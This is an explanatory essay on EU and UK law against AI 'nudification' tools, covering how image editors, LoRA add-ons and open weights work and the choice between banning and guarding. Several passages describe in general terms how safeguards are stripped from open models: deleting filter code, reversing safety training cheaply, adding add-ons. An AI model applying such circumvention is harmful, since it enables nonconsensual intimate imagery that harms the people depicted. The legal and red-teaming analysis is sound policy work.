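# When to Ban a Generative AI Capability and When to Guard It

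## Face, voice and image generators and how they are controlled

Generative AI tools can make a clothed person in a photograph appear nude, imitate a voice from a recording or put one person's face on another's body. Lawmakers can ban these tools or allow them and require safeguards against abuse. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual or nude images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement that day, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

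Whether to ban a tool or guard it depends a good deal on how the tool works and who has a copy.

### How image generators and editors work

Most image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. The developer takes a very large collection of captioned pictures, spoils each one with random noise, and trains a neural network to undo the damage. In the variant that Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe for the models of the German company Black Forest Labs, the spoiling is a plain mixture. If x is the picture (in a compressed form) and ε is random noise, the network receives

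z = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

where t runs from 0, a clean picture, to 1, pure noise. At t = 0.3 the network sees seven parts picture to three parts noise. It also receives the caption and the value of t, and it has to estimate ε − x, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, until the squared error of that estimate is as small as the developer can make it.

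To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards, starting at t = 1 with pure noise and a caption from the user. The network estimates a direction, the program takes a small step against it, and this repeats until the noise is gone. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) explains that each step moves towards the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. Early on, very many images fit, so the average is blurry and only the rough layout takes shape. Detail appears as fewer candidates remain. The plain procedure needs 50 to 250 passes through the network. Black Forest Labs shortened it with an extra round of training, cutting the time for a picture of about a million pixels to three to five seconds.

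An image editor works the same way but also takes a picture, which it alters according to an instruction in ordinary words. According to *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), older editors used a different kind of network and mostly handled narrow subjects such as faces or hair, and diffusion models have dominated the field only since 2022. FLUX.1 Kontext is a single network that edits a picture if given one and otherwise generates one from scratch. Black Forest Labs made it by further training a finished text-to-image model on millions of examples that link one picture to another through an instruction.

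Such an editor is good at keeping a person recognisable. Batifol and colleagues edit a photograph of a woman with three successive instructions, which take an object off her face, move her to a street in Freiburg and make it snow, and she is recognisably the same woman throughout. They also used face-recognition software to compare faces before and after an edit, and their model changed them less than competing models did.

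Tools that edit photos of real people are useful to families and advertisers, and also to somebody who wants a fake nude of a colleague. Zang and colleagues list replacing an object, changing its material and altering a person's pose among the standard editing tasks. An editor that can replace a person's jacket with a raincoat already has most of what it needs to remove the jacket. Whether the result is a convincing nude depends on the images of naked bodies in the model's training data and on whether anything blocks the request. A function that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes is usually called dual use. Voice cloning and face swapping work differently, but they trouble regulators for the same reason, which is that the user supplies a sample of a real person and the system reproduces the likeness in new material.

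### Fine-tuning, add-on models and open weights

*Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, defines fine-tuning as training an existing model further on additional data to change its abilities or tendencies. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it can also add skills. InstructPix2Pix, one of the early image editors that follow instructions, is the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on synthetic examples of edits. Researchers have since fine-tuned a model on a single picture to get variants of it.

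Fine-tuning every weight of a large model requires powerful hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on instead. A network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, and a 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million of them. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and trains two much smaller ones, of say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and the software adds their product to the original table when it runs the model. The two small tables together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than a hundredth as many as the original. The resulting file does nothing by itself but gives the base model a new subject or style, such as a particular woman's face or a particular painter's manner. Hobbyists train these files on a few dozen pictures or fewer and swap them online. This training is becoming unnecessary for likenesses, because editors like FLUX.1 Kontext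 can work from one uploaded photograph.

All of this requires having the model's weights. A company can keep them on its own computers and offer the model over the internet, which lets it see every request, refuse any of them, and change its rules quickly. Or it can publish the weights for download, which is what "open weights" means. Anyone can then run the model on their own machine, fine-tune it and attach add-ons without the company's involvement. The open-weights version of FLUX.1 Kontext, from Black Forest Labs, has 12 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 24 gigabytes, less disk space than many video games need.

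Open models compete with commercial ones. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) names FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit as strong open editors and Nano Banana and Seedream 4.0 as commercial ones. The two forms of release can also be combined, since someone who has downloaded an open model can sell access to it through a website. To the visitor, this looks like any other online service, but it has only the safeguards its operator chooses to install.

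### Where controls can sit

A developer, a company or a state can intervene at six points between the first training picture and the image that is posted in a victim's school chat group.

Developers can control an image generator earliest through its training data. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) reports that OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and that the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 also removed sexual material. A model that has seen few naked bodies draws them badly. But a developer who discovers the problem after training has to start again.

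The developer can also train the model itself to refuse certain requests or fail at them. Black Forest Labs did this for FLUX.1 Kontext, with filtering and adversarial training (training against deliberate attempts to get round the restriction) aimed at nonconsensual intimate images and child abuse material. Such training makes models less useful, because models that learn to refuse also refuse some harmless requests.

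A generator run as a service allows the widest choice of controls. The operator can screen the instruction, check the finished picture before releasing it, verify who its customers are, and suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. Early filters blocked harmless requests and missed harmful ones. In 2023 DALL-E 2 rejected a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, but a user who wanted gore could ask for "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid". Screening has improved since, but even a better classifier cannot determine from a photograph of a private person whether that person consented. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the new ban, therefore calls for services that offer sexual images of real people to have reliable means of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent.

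Distributors are the next point of control. They include app stores, search engines, payment firms and the sites that host models for download. They are chokepoints because few people would find an undressing app without them. On the day the ban began, the Commission sent formal requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep such apps off their services. According to the Commission, app stores are often the main way people find these apps. Websites are harder to control through distributors. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, though one day is too short to judge enforcement.

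Laws have traditionally targeted the user. By 2023, several jurisdictions had introduced rules on making or spreading pornographic fakes of people who had not consented. These penalties do not burden honest users, but they apply only after the image exists and someone has identified the culprit.

The last point of control is the published output. A generator can hide a mark in every picture it makes so that platforms can recognise the picture, and platforms can compare uploads with a database of known abusive images. Since 2 December 2026, the EU duty to mark AI output in machine-readable form has also covered generative systems that were on the market before August (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Marks help a lot against political forgeries, which do harm because people believe them, but they do much less for a woman whose classmates are passing round a nude they all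 know is fake. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, made this point about the new ban, calling removal after the fact, or transparency, "not nearly enough".

### What is left once the weights are public

Publishing the weights leaves some of these controls standing and does away with others.

| Control point | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Training data | The gap stays in the model, but fine-tuning or an add-on can fill it |
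| Model | Further training can strip out refusals |
| Service | Nothing remains for a person who runs the model at home |
| Distributor | Stores, search engines and hosts can still remove apps, sites and files, but not copies already on private disks |
| User | Penalties still apply, without a provider's logs to serve as evidence |
| Published output | Marks that the service adds disappear; platforms can still scan uploads and delete them |

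Controls at the service weaken the most when a model's weights are released. Filters on instructions and pictures are separate software that runs alongside the model, so whoever controls the computer can switch them off. Anderljung and Hazell note that in early versions of Stable Diffusion this meant deleting a few lines of code. Trained refusals are part of the weights and take slightly more effort to remove. Clifford, writing when GPT-4 was current, cites a study in which researchers reversed the safety training of several of Meta's open Llama text models for under $200. Filtering the training data is probably the hardest control to undo, because an attacker has to supply the missing material instead of unlocking it. But the base model can already generate skin, light and anatomy in general, so an add-on file may be enough to supply the rest.

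Some identifying marks could survive the publication of a model's weights. Anderljung and Hazell describe a technique that builds a distinct fingerprint into each copy of the weights, so that an image can be traced to the person who received that copy. This requires the developer to give each copy to someone it can identify, rather than post the weights for anyone to download. Anderljung and Hazell also suggest that developers train detectors for their own open models and keep the detectors private.

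The European Union's regulation takes account of how a provider releases a system. It mentions tracking and reporting misuse as a possible measure for providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface. When people get round the safeguards, the correction the law expects depends on how the provider released the system, with open-source release as the named example. This is realistic because nobody can recall a released file. For the same reason, most of an open model's protection has to be in place on the day of release.

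### Forbidding an act, forbidding a tool, requiring a safeguard

Small camera drones illustrate the legal options. A state can forbid people to fly them over airports. It can require makers to build in a geofence, a virtual boundary where the drone gives a warning and hovers, as many commercial drones already do. Or it can ban the sale of drones.

The rule against flying over airports lets people keep their drones and punishes pilots who break it, if the police can find them. The geofence stops careless pilots without a search and inconveniences only people who fly near an airport, but an owner who can rewrite the drone's software can remove it. A ban on sales would affect both careless and malicious pilots, but hardly anyone proposes one because it would also take drones away from farmers, surveyors and wedding photographers. Support for a ban would grow quickly if a shop began selling a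 device that did nothing except disturb aircraft.

Generative tools face the same three kinds of rule. A use ban forbids an act, such as sharing a fake intimate image, but leaves the tool lawful. A capability ban forbids the tool itself. The United Kingdom has gone this far by making it an offence to make or supply nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on the offence. The third kind of rule leaves the tool on sale but requires a safeguard, such as a consent check or a filter. Required safeguards are less effective on a generator with public weights than on a hosted service, because users can alter the generator, much as a drone's owner can rewrite its software.

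The EU prohibits using an AI system to make intimate images without consent, even if the system itself is lawful. It also bans from the market any system intended for making such images. A general-purpose system that could foreseeably produce them is banned only if it lacks adequate safeguards. A developer can therefore keep an ordinary photo editor on the market by adding safeguards, but adding them would not make it legal to sell an app intended for undressing strangers.

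## What it means to ban a capability

Arguments about generative AI often confuse capabilities, tools, purposes and uses. A capability is something people can get a system to do, whatever their reason. A tool is a specific thing somebody builds, sells or keeps, such as an app, a website or a file of weights. A purpose is what a person wants the tool for, and a seller's purpose may differ from a customer's. A use is what one person does with the tool on one occasion.

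A clothes shop's virtual try-on app has the capability to redraw a photographed person in other clothes or, if nothing blocks the request, without clothes. The shop's purpose is to sell coats. A customer who uploads a photograph of his neighbour may have a different purpose, and the fake nude he makes of her is a use of that capability.

Laws regulate conduct, so they can't ban a capability directly. They have to forbid people to do something with certain tools, and define those tools. A definition based on capability alone would cover a clothing try-on app as well as an undressing app. A definition based on purpose would exempt the try-on app, but the seller of an undressing app could try to avoid the ban by calling it a fashion assistant. The EU and the UK both start from purpose, and much of their drafting deals with sellers who lie about their product's purpose or don't care how customers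 use it.

### From forbidding a use to forbidding possession

The mildest legal response is a use ban. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes a 2025 law that made it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further and covers the tools themselves. These laws and the EU's ban include an example of each step on the scale.

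| Rule | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use ban | The harmful act | Creating an intimate image without consent (England and Wales) |
| Required safeguards | Supplying the tool unprotected | General image generators (EU) |
| Licensing | Acting without a permit | Ministerial permission to hold generators of child abuse images for testing (UK) |
| Supply ban | Offering the tool to others | Systems intended to make intimate images without consent (EU) |
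| Ban on making | Building or adapting the tool, even if nobody else gets it | Nudification tools (England and Wales) |
| Possession ban | Keeping a copy | Generators of child abuse images (UK) |

The order depends on how much otherwise lawful conduct a rule removes, not on how severely it punishes. South Korea's maximum sentence for creating a sexual deepfake is seven years in prison, according to Bailie, while the maximum for supplying a nudification tool in England and Wales is three. Licensing is the hardest rule to place because its effect depends on how many permits the regulator grants. Granting them to almost every applicant interferes less than a strict duty to install safeguards, while granting two a year is more or less a ban.

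Rules further down the table apply earlier. Possession is easy to prove because the police need only the suspect's hard disk, but a ban on it also puts researchers and investigators who hold the same file for good reasons at risk of prosecution. Possession bans therefore tend to include a list of defences.

### The EU prohibition, clause by clause

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits a short list of practices. The EU added two more through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law meant mainly to simplify the Act. A scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, prompted the additions. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* reports that X filled with sexualised fakes of women and girls after Grok gained picture editing in late December 2025. Because Grok is a general assistant,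 a ban limited to dedicated undressing apps would not have covered it.

The first addition, point (ba), protects both adults and children. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. Nobody may place such a system on the market (offer it in the EU for the first time), put it into service (supply it to a user for first use, or start using it themselves) or use it.

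Recital 12 of the regulation explains the limits of these terms. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before an EU law's articles. They help courts interpret the articles but do not create rules.) The intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts, so a fake of a colleague in a bikini she never wore falls outside the ban. The person has to look realistic, but the scene does not. A believable nude of her standing on the moon therefore counts, even if the body looks nothing like hers, while a cartoon does not. The ban also covers audio, so a cloned voice in a sexual recording counts. Consent has to be explicit and specific to "that generation or manipulation", so a woman who agreed to one picture has not agreed to the next.

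Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive. It applies even if nobody is identifiable, and regardless of consent. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a Swedish commentary on the new rules, reads it as covering fictional children too. The only exception is for people whom national law entitles to handle such material (the "without right" defence), as it may entitle police officers during an investigation.

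Both points sound absolute, but a new paragraph 1a narrows them. For providers, the people and companies that develop AI systems and bring them to market, the rule has this form:

supply is illegal if P, or if F and not S

P means making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose. F means the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, without significant modification. S means the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse the provider observes or hears about.

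The intended-purpose test does not depend on S, so it is a capability ban. A working filter would remove the very function that the seller of an undressing app is selling. The foreseeable-outcome test in effect imposes a duty to guard and enforces it by prohibiting the unguarded product. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explanation by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines that take reports of such material, accordingly stresses that the EU has not banned image generation as a whole.

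Consent matters to the intended-purpose test. A website that turns customers' own photographs into erotic pictures is intended to make lawful sexual images of real people. Such a site needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, as the regulation calls for. A box that the customer ticks on behalf of the woman in the photograph does not show that she consented.

The foreseeable-outcome test also covers sellers who disguise what their product is for. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so an undressing app sold as a fashion assistant might pass the intended-purpose test. It would still fail the foreseeable-outcome test, because it makes nude images of anyone on request and has no safeguards to prevent this.

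A general tool can be illegal only if the outcome is reproducible, so a nude that a generator produces once by accident and cannot be made to produce again does not count. The outcome must also follow from the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or the functions it offers users. Here the law treats the capability as evidence of what the provider should have foreseen.

Recital 12 lists many possible safeguards for providers, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The assessment has to allow for users who try to get round the safeguards by foreseeable means. Because the state of the art advances, a filter that was adequate in December 2026 may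 not be two years later.

The rule is simpler for deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority. They break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A photographer who retouches landscapes with an editor that has no safeguards does not break the ban, even if the editor accidentally produces a nude. Someone who gets around the safeguards of a well-protected editor to undress a colleague in a photo does break it, even though the editor's provider may have done nothing wrong.

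This probably does not reach private individuals, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity, and the 2026 regulation did not change that definition. On a plain reading, a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate on his own phone is not a deployer, and his case falls under national criminal law. A court could still hold that harming somebody else is not a purely personal activity.

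The last exception in paragraph 1b covers changes to existing intimate material that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor alter the nature of the sexual activity. Recital 12 gives the examples of a new background, an added heading and better contrast. The wording fits face swapping badly, because putting an actress's face on a performer in a pornographic video leaves the body as exposed as before and the activity the same. The better reading is surely that the actress's exposure has gone from nothing to complete, since the ban covers realistic depictions of her whether or not the body is hers. But the exception does not state this, so a seller of face-swapping software has reason to argue the opposite.

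### Fines and draft guidelines

Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to Jarovsky, the higher figure is the limit for large firms and, for this ban, for small mid-caps (an EU category for companies that have just outgrown small-business status), while the lower figure is the limit for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups. The maximum is €140 million for a group with €2 billion in turnover and €70,000 for an undressing site that takes €1 million a year. The ceiling therefore threatens a big platform that neglects its safeguards far more than the small operators whose business is undressing people.

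National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI. According to the Commission, individuals can also complain to the authorities or go straight to court. The ban covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up version of the Act). Compliance in the first days was poor.

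The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027, so companies must obey the ban before the guidelines are final. The final version will not settle disputes if it has the same standing as the guidelines it supplements, the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. Those are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the prohibitions mean.

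### The British offences

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, five months before the EU ban. It adds section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, part of the criminal law of England and Wales. The new section makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A thing includes a program, electronic information and a service, and a generator is anything that creates such images or facilitates their creation. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

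The prosecution does not have to prove what the maker intended. It only has to prove that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied the thing for this use. A jury could look at the name, advertisements, sample pictures and price list, and would not be misled for long by a fashion label on an undressing app. British law uses this test to reach sellers who disguise a product's purpose, while the EU uses the foreseeable-outcome test.

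Parliament also treated consent differently. The EU prohibits systems for making images without consent. The British definition of a generator does not mention consent, so the offence also covers a tool for making fake nudes of willing adults. Its maker then has to prove, as a defence, that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it without the consent of the person shown. So British law also contains a duty to guard, but only as a defence for someone who would otherwise be convicted.

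Further defences protect the security services, staff of the communications regulator Ofcom in their online safety work, and people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Websites that store users' files, including sites that host downloadable models, are not liable as long as they do not know that a file is a generator and promptly remove it once they do. Directors and managers who consent to a company's offence, or connive at it, are also guilty. Possession is not an offence under section 66I, so a man who only downloads an undressing app does not break that section, but if he uses it on a colleague, he commits the 2025 offence of creating the image.

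Parliament went further for tools that make child abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for creating such images or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer one. The next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The maximum sentence is five years. Having taken all reasonable steps is not a defence, since no amount of checking could make the product acceptable. People who did not know what a file was, and had no cause to suspect it, have a defence to possession and supply. People who received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time have a defence to possession only.

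As of 25 August 2026, the government had not brought these sections into force. The EU is preparing similar rules. According to INHOPE, Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 to update the 2011 directive to cover AI systems specifically designed or adapted to make child abuse material. Once the EU formally adopts the rules, each member state would have to write them into its own criminal law.

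### Six hard cases

A dedicated undressing app is the easy case. Under the EU rule, its intended purpose is to undress people without their consent, so safeguards cannot exempt it from the ban. In England, a reasonable person would see what the app was for, and a developer who only asks customers to tick a consent box has hardly taken all reasonable steps.

The two laws differ on a general image editor with no filter. Suppose it turns a photograph of a clothed woman into a convincing nude whenever somebody asks. The EU's foreseeable-outcome test makes it illegal to put that editor on the market. The developer may still build and work on it, because recital 12 expressly leaves the development of technical capabilities unrestricted. But removing sexual images from the training data can also be a safeguard, so an editor without a filter may well comply if its model can then produce only smooth,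 doll-like bodies.

Under British law, the same unfiltered editor is probably legal to sell. The offence in section 66I depends on whether somebody made or supplied the tool *for use* as a generator of fake intimate images, and most people would say that a photo editor is for editing photos. But if a company learned from its logs that half its customers were using the editor to undress people, and responded by buying advertisements on pornographic sites, that would give a jury evidence that it supplied the editor for that use. Section 66I does not settle whether a company that learned the same thing and did nothing would also be guilty, so a court will have to decide.

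Now give the editor a filter that sometimes fails. The EU's article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither comes with a number, and the number matters because users can try again. If a filter lets through 1 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

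1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a filter misses 1 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5 per cent after five attempts and 63 per cent after a hundred. The same filter is therefore fairly strong on a service that suspends an account after five blocked requests and weak on a service that lets people keep trying. An authority that looked only at the filter's error rate would miss this, so it makes sense that the recital lists abuse detection. A provider also has a much stronger case if it closes the gaps that users report, since correcting misuse is part of the test. How much failure the law tolerates is still unsettled, and the answer will probably differ between a hosted service and a program that people run at home.

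In Britain, an imperfect filter would rarely be an issue, because an ordinary editor does not meet the definition. If the filter did become an issue, a maker who had taken all reasonable steps could be acquitted even if some fakes got through.

The AI Act's new prohibitions refer to AI systems, which makes it harder to tell whether they cover downloadable models that must be fine-tuned first. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Alexandersson notes that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to prohibited practices, but that it is not obvious whether distributing weights alone falls under the ban. Someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for undressing people can fall under the ban.

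Even if a file of weights did count as a system, its publisher could argue that the model makes nudes only after significant technical modification. Nobody has yet defined "significant". Retraining a large model from scratch surely qualifies, but deleting a few lines of code to switch off a filter surely doesn't, so a filter of that sort gives a publisher little legal protection. Training a small add-on with a few dozen pictures falls in between. An expert can do it in an evening, while most people can't do it at all, although they can download an add-on that an expert has made. Most open models would pass a test based on what the least skilled user can do alone, but many would fail one based on what a user can do with files that anybody can find in a minute.

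The British definition avoids the dispute over models and systems, because weights are plainly "information in electronic form". But it also has difficulty with purpose. The publisher of a general model has not made it to generate fake intimate images, while someone who fine-tunes it to undress people has adapted it for that purpose.

An add-on that reproduces a named person is harder still. Suppose a local news presenter's face is used, without her being asked, to make a file that lets an image generator reproduce it. The file contains no nude images, but anyone who loads it into a generator that permits nudity can produce nude images of her in any scene. The EU tests fit this case poorly because the file alone is hardly an AI system, its stated purpose is to reproduce a likeness, and the intimate image exists only once a user combines the file with a generator. Alexandersson treats someone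 who makes an add-on in order to undress people as a provider, but the maker of this file would deny that aim.

British law is better suited to this case because it covers anything that *facilitates* the creation of the images, and it depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from the circumstances. If the file sits among pornographic models with explicit sample pictures, a reasonable person would easily conclude that it is meant for making such images. If its maker posts it without comment on a general hobby site, the offence probably does not apply, though the file can do the presenter just as much harm. Either site must promptly remove a file once it knows that the file is a generator, but it may not be able to tell.

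The last case concerns people who test models to protect children. To find out whether a generator can make abuse images, they have to try to make them, and to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed, they have to remove them. In the EU, recital 13 counts legitimate red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, among the activities that a "without right" defence can cover. But that defence comes from national law, so the same test could be lawful in one member state and a violation in another.

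The UK has chosen something like a licence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, a government summary, describes a Technology Testing Defence, under which the Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations to possess these generators, for example to test what models can do. The summary mentions only possession, but a tester who fine-tunes a model to see how quickly its safeguards fail has also adapted it, which is a separate part of the offence. Testers could use the defence for work to prevent or detect crime, but they would have to prove it in court, after an arrest.

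In the EU, testing for fake nudes of adults raises the opposite problem, because point (ba) has no "without right" exception. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but a team that uses photographs of real people to test an image editor already on sale is using it to generate the prohibited images. The team can avoid this by photographing volunteers who agree in writing to each test, or by using invented faces, since an invented person is not identifiable. Child-protection testers have neither option, because no child can consent and the ban also covers invented children.

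## The argument for a ban, premise by premise

In the EU, no safeguard can save an app intended for undressing people without their consent, while a photo editor may stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough. Anyone who wants to treat another tool as harshly as the undressing app has to show five things:

1. Misuse does grave harm.
2. The tool has little legitimate value, or honest users can get the same benefit another way.
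3. Safeguards cannot hold misuse to a tolerable level.
4. Lawmakers can draw a line around the capability, so that the ban leaves other tools alone.
5. The ban would cut misuse by more than safeguards do.

All five premises are matters of degree. A tool with moderate legitimate value may still deserve a ban if its misuse is severe enough, and a nearly worthless tool may not deserve one if the ban would change nothing.

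### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell worked out much of this reasoning in 2023. They start from what they call the misuse chain, the steps by which a misuse leads to harm. First, someone obtains the capabilities that the misuse requires, which include things other than AI, such as chemicals or convincing social media accounts. The misuse then harms people, as when a fake nude reaches the victim's classmates. Other people respond afterwards, for instance by prosecuting whoever made it. A state can step in at any of these stages by keeping the undressing tool from the culprit, making platforms block the picture, or punishing him.

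Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene at the later stages where that works, because an early restriction affects more innocent people. A prosecutor knows what someone made and whom they sent it to, which a developer deciding whether to release an editor doesn't know. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their summary for general readers, gives the example of a language model that may not write about violence, which makes it useless for novels that mention any. They call this the misuse-use tradeoff, because almost every measure against misuse also hinders use.

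To estimate the tradeoff, they multiply two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of honest uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

Their prose defines targetedness as the inverse of the printed formula, with the lost use in the numerator, but only the formula fits their view that a high ratio favours a measure. Multiplying the two gives the harm a measure prevents divided by the value it destroys, so a result above 1 means the measure is better than doing nothing.

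Suppose, with invented figures, that a photo editor is misused once for every 1,000 honest edits, and that one misuse does as much harm as 500 honest edits do good. The value ratio is 0.5. A filter that blocks 80 per cent of misuses and 4 per cent of honest edits has a targetedness of 20, so the product is 10. Withdrawing the editor blocks all misuses and all honest edits, which gives a targetedness of 1 and a product of 0.5. If nine in ten uses of an app were misuses, with the same harm and benefit per use, the value ratio would be 4,500. Withdrawing that app would clearly be worthwhile, even though it would also block every honest user.

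Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting a capability is more likely to be warranted in three circumstances: measures at other stages do not work well enough, the potential harm is large, and a well-targeted restriction is available. Their summary asks for "some or all" of these. The 2025 journal version, co-written with Moritz von Knebel, adds the hedge "in some circumstances" and the example of efforts to screen orders for synthetic DNA because of fears that AI could help someone make a bioweapon.

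Their restrictions on capabilities include output filters, identity checks and hidden marks as well as bans. Their argument therefore shows when a state should act on the tool, but not whether it should ban or guard it. The requirement that a ban do better than safeguards is meant to settle that.

### Grave harm

Lawful products often cause grave harm. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. An opponent of bans can agree that a fake nude may ruin a girl's life and still think that the boy who made it did the harm, and that the law should deal with him.

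Grave harm doesn't justify a ban by itself, but it affects how much a state should be willing to give up to prevent it. Anderljung and Hazell distinguish harm that is large compared with a tool's benefits from harm that is large in absolute terms. They put DeepNude, an early undressing app, in the first group. They call it "a blessing, not a curse" when a restriction reduces the value of such a system to zero, and they think we should prefer that some capabilities did not exist.

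Anderljung and Hazell's example of harm that is large in absolute terms is MegaSyn, a program that invents molecules for drug discovery. In 2021 two researchers reversed its scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop they had more than 40,000 candidate toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The legitimate value of drug discovery software explains why Anderljung and Hazell do not propose to ban it, even though a chemical attack could be far worse than anything an undressing app can do. They suggest offering the software through an online interface that withholds the most toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need them and a log that the police could use.

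Some may also doubt that AI has made the harm worse, since people could fake photographs long before it. Anderljung and Hazell answer that a convincing fake used to take time and skill and usually reached few people, whereas people can now make one quickly and with little skill using a generator, then spread it widely on a social network.

The harm might also fade. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that societies typically adapt to the risks of new technologies over time, citing the rise and fall in pedestrian collisions and in smoking. If so, a ban would be an overreaction. This is more plausible for fraud than for sexual images. A family can agree on a code word to protect itself from callers with cloned voices, but no habit protects a girl from a fake nude, which humiliates her even when everybody knows it is fake. Besides, smoking did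 not decline through changes in habit alone, since governments also taxed cigarettes, banned advertising for them and banned smoking in restaurants.

### Little legitimate value

The seller of almost any tool can name an honest use for it, and American copyright law has treated that as close to a complete defence. In 1976 the film studios Universal and Disney sued Sony because some owners of its Betamax video recorder were taping the studios' programmes. In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that selling copying equipment does not make the seller responsible for customers' infringements if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

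Sony could show such a use easily. Most owners taped a programme to watch once at a more convenient time, and many broadcasters did not mind. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day, testified that recording it was a real service to them. The majority required only that a significant amount of recording be lawful, whether or not it outweighed the unlawful recording. The trial judge had already called an order depriving the public of the machine "an extremely harsh remedy".

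The Betamax case is a strong argument against banning anything for lack of legitimate value, because people find out what a tool is good for by using it. If the studios had won, they would have suppressed the home video recorder or imposed a fee on it. Home video later became one of Hollywood's largest sources of income. Somebody who calls a generative tool worthless in its second year may be making the same mistake.

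The Supreme Court limited this protection in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people exchange files directly between their computers. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90 per cent of the files on one of the networks were copyrighted. The companies asked the court to rule that a product loses its protection if people use it mainly for infringement. The court refused to set a percentage. It held instead that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for users' infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses.

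The judges inferred that aim from how the two firms did business. Both had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service facing legal trouble for the same thing. Neither had tried to build a filter. Both made their money from advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing. The court added that the advertising model alone would not have proved the aim. An undressing site that buys advertisements promising to strip any woman in a photograph would very likely lose under this rule, even if a few customers upload pictures of themselves.

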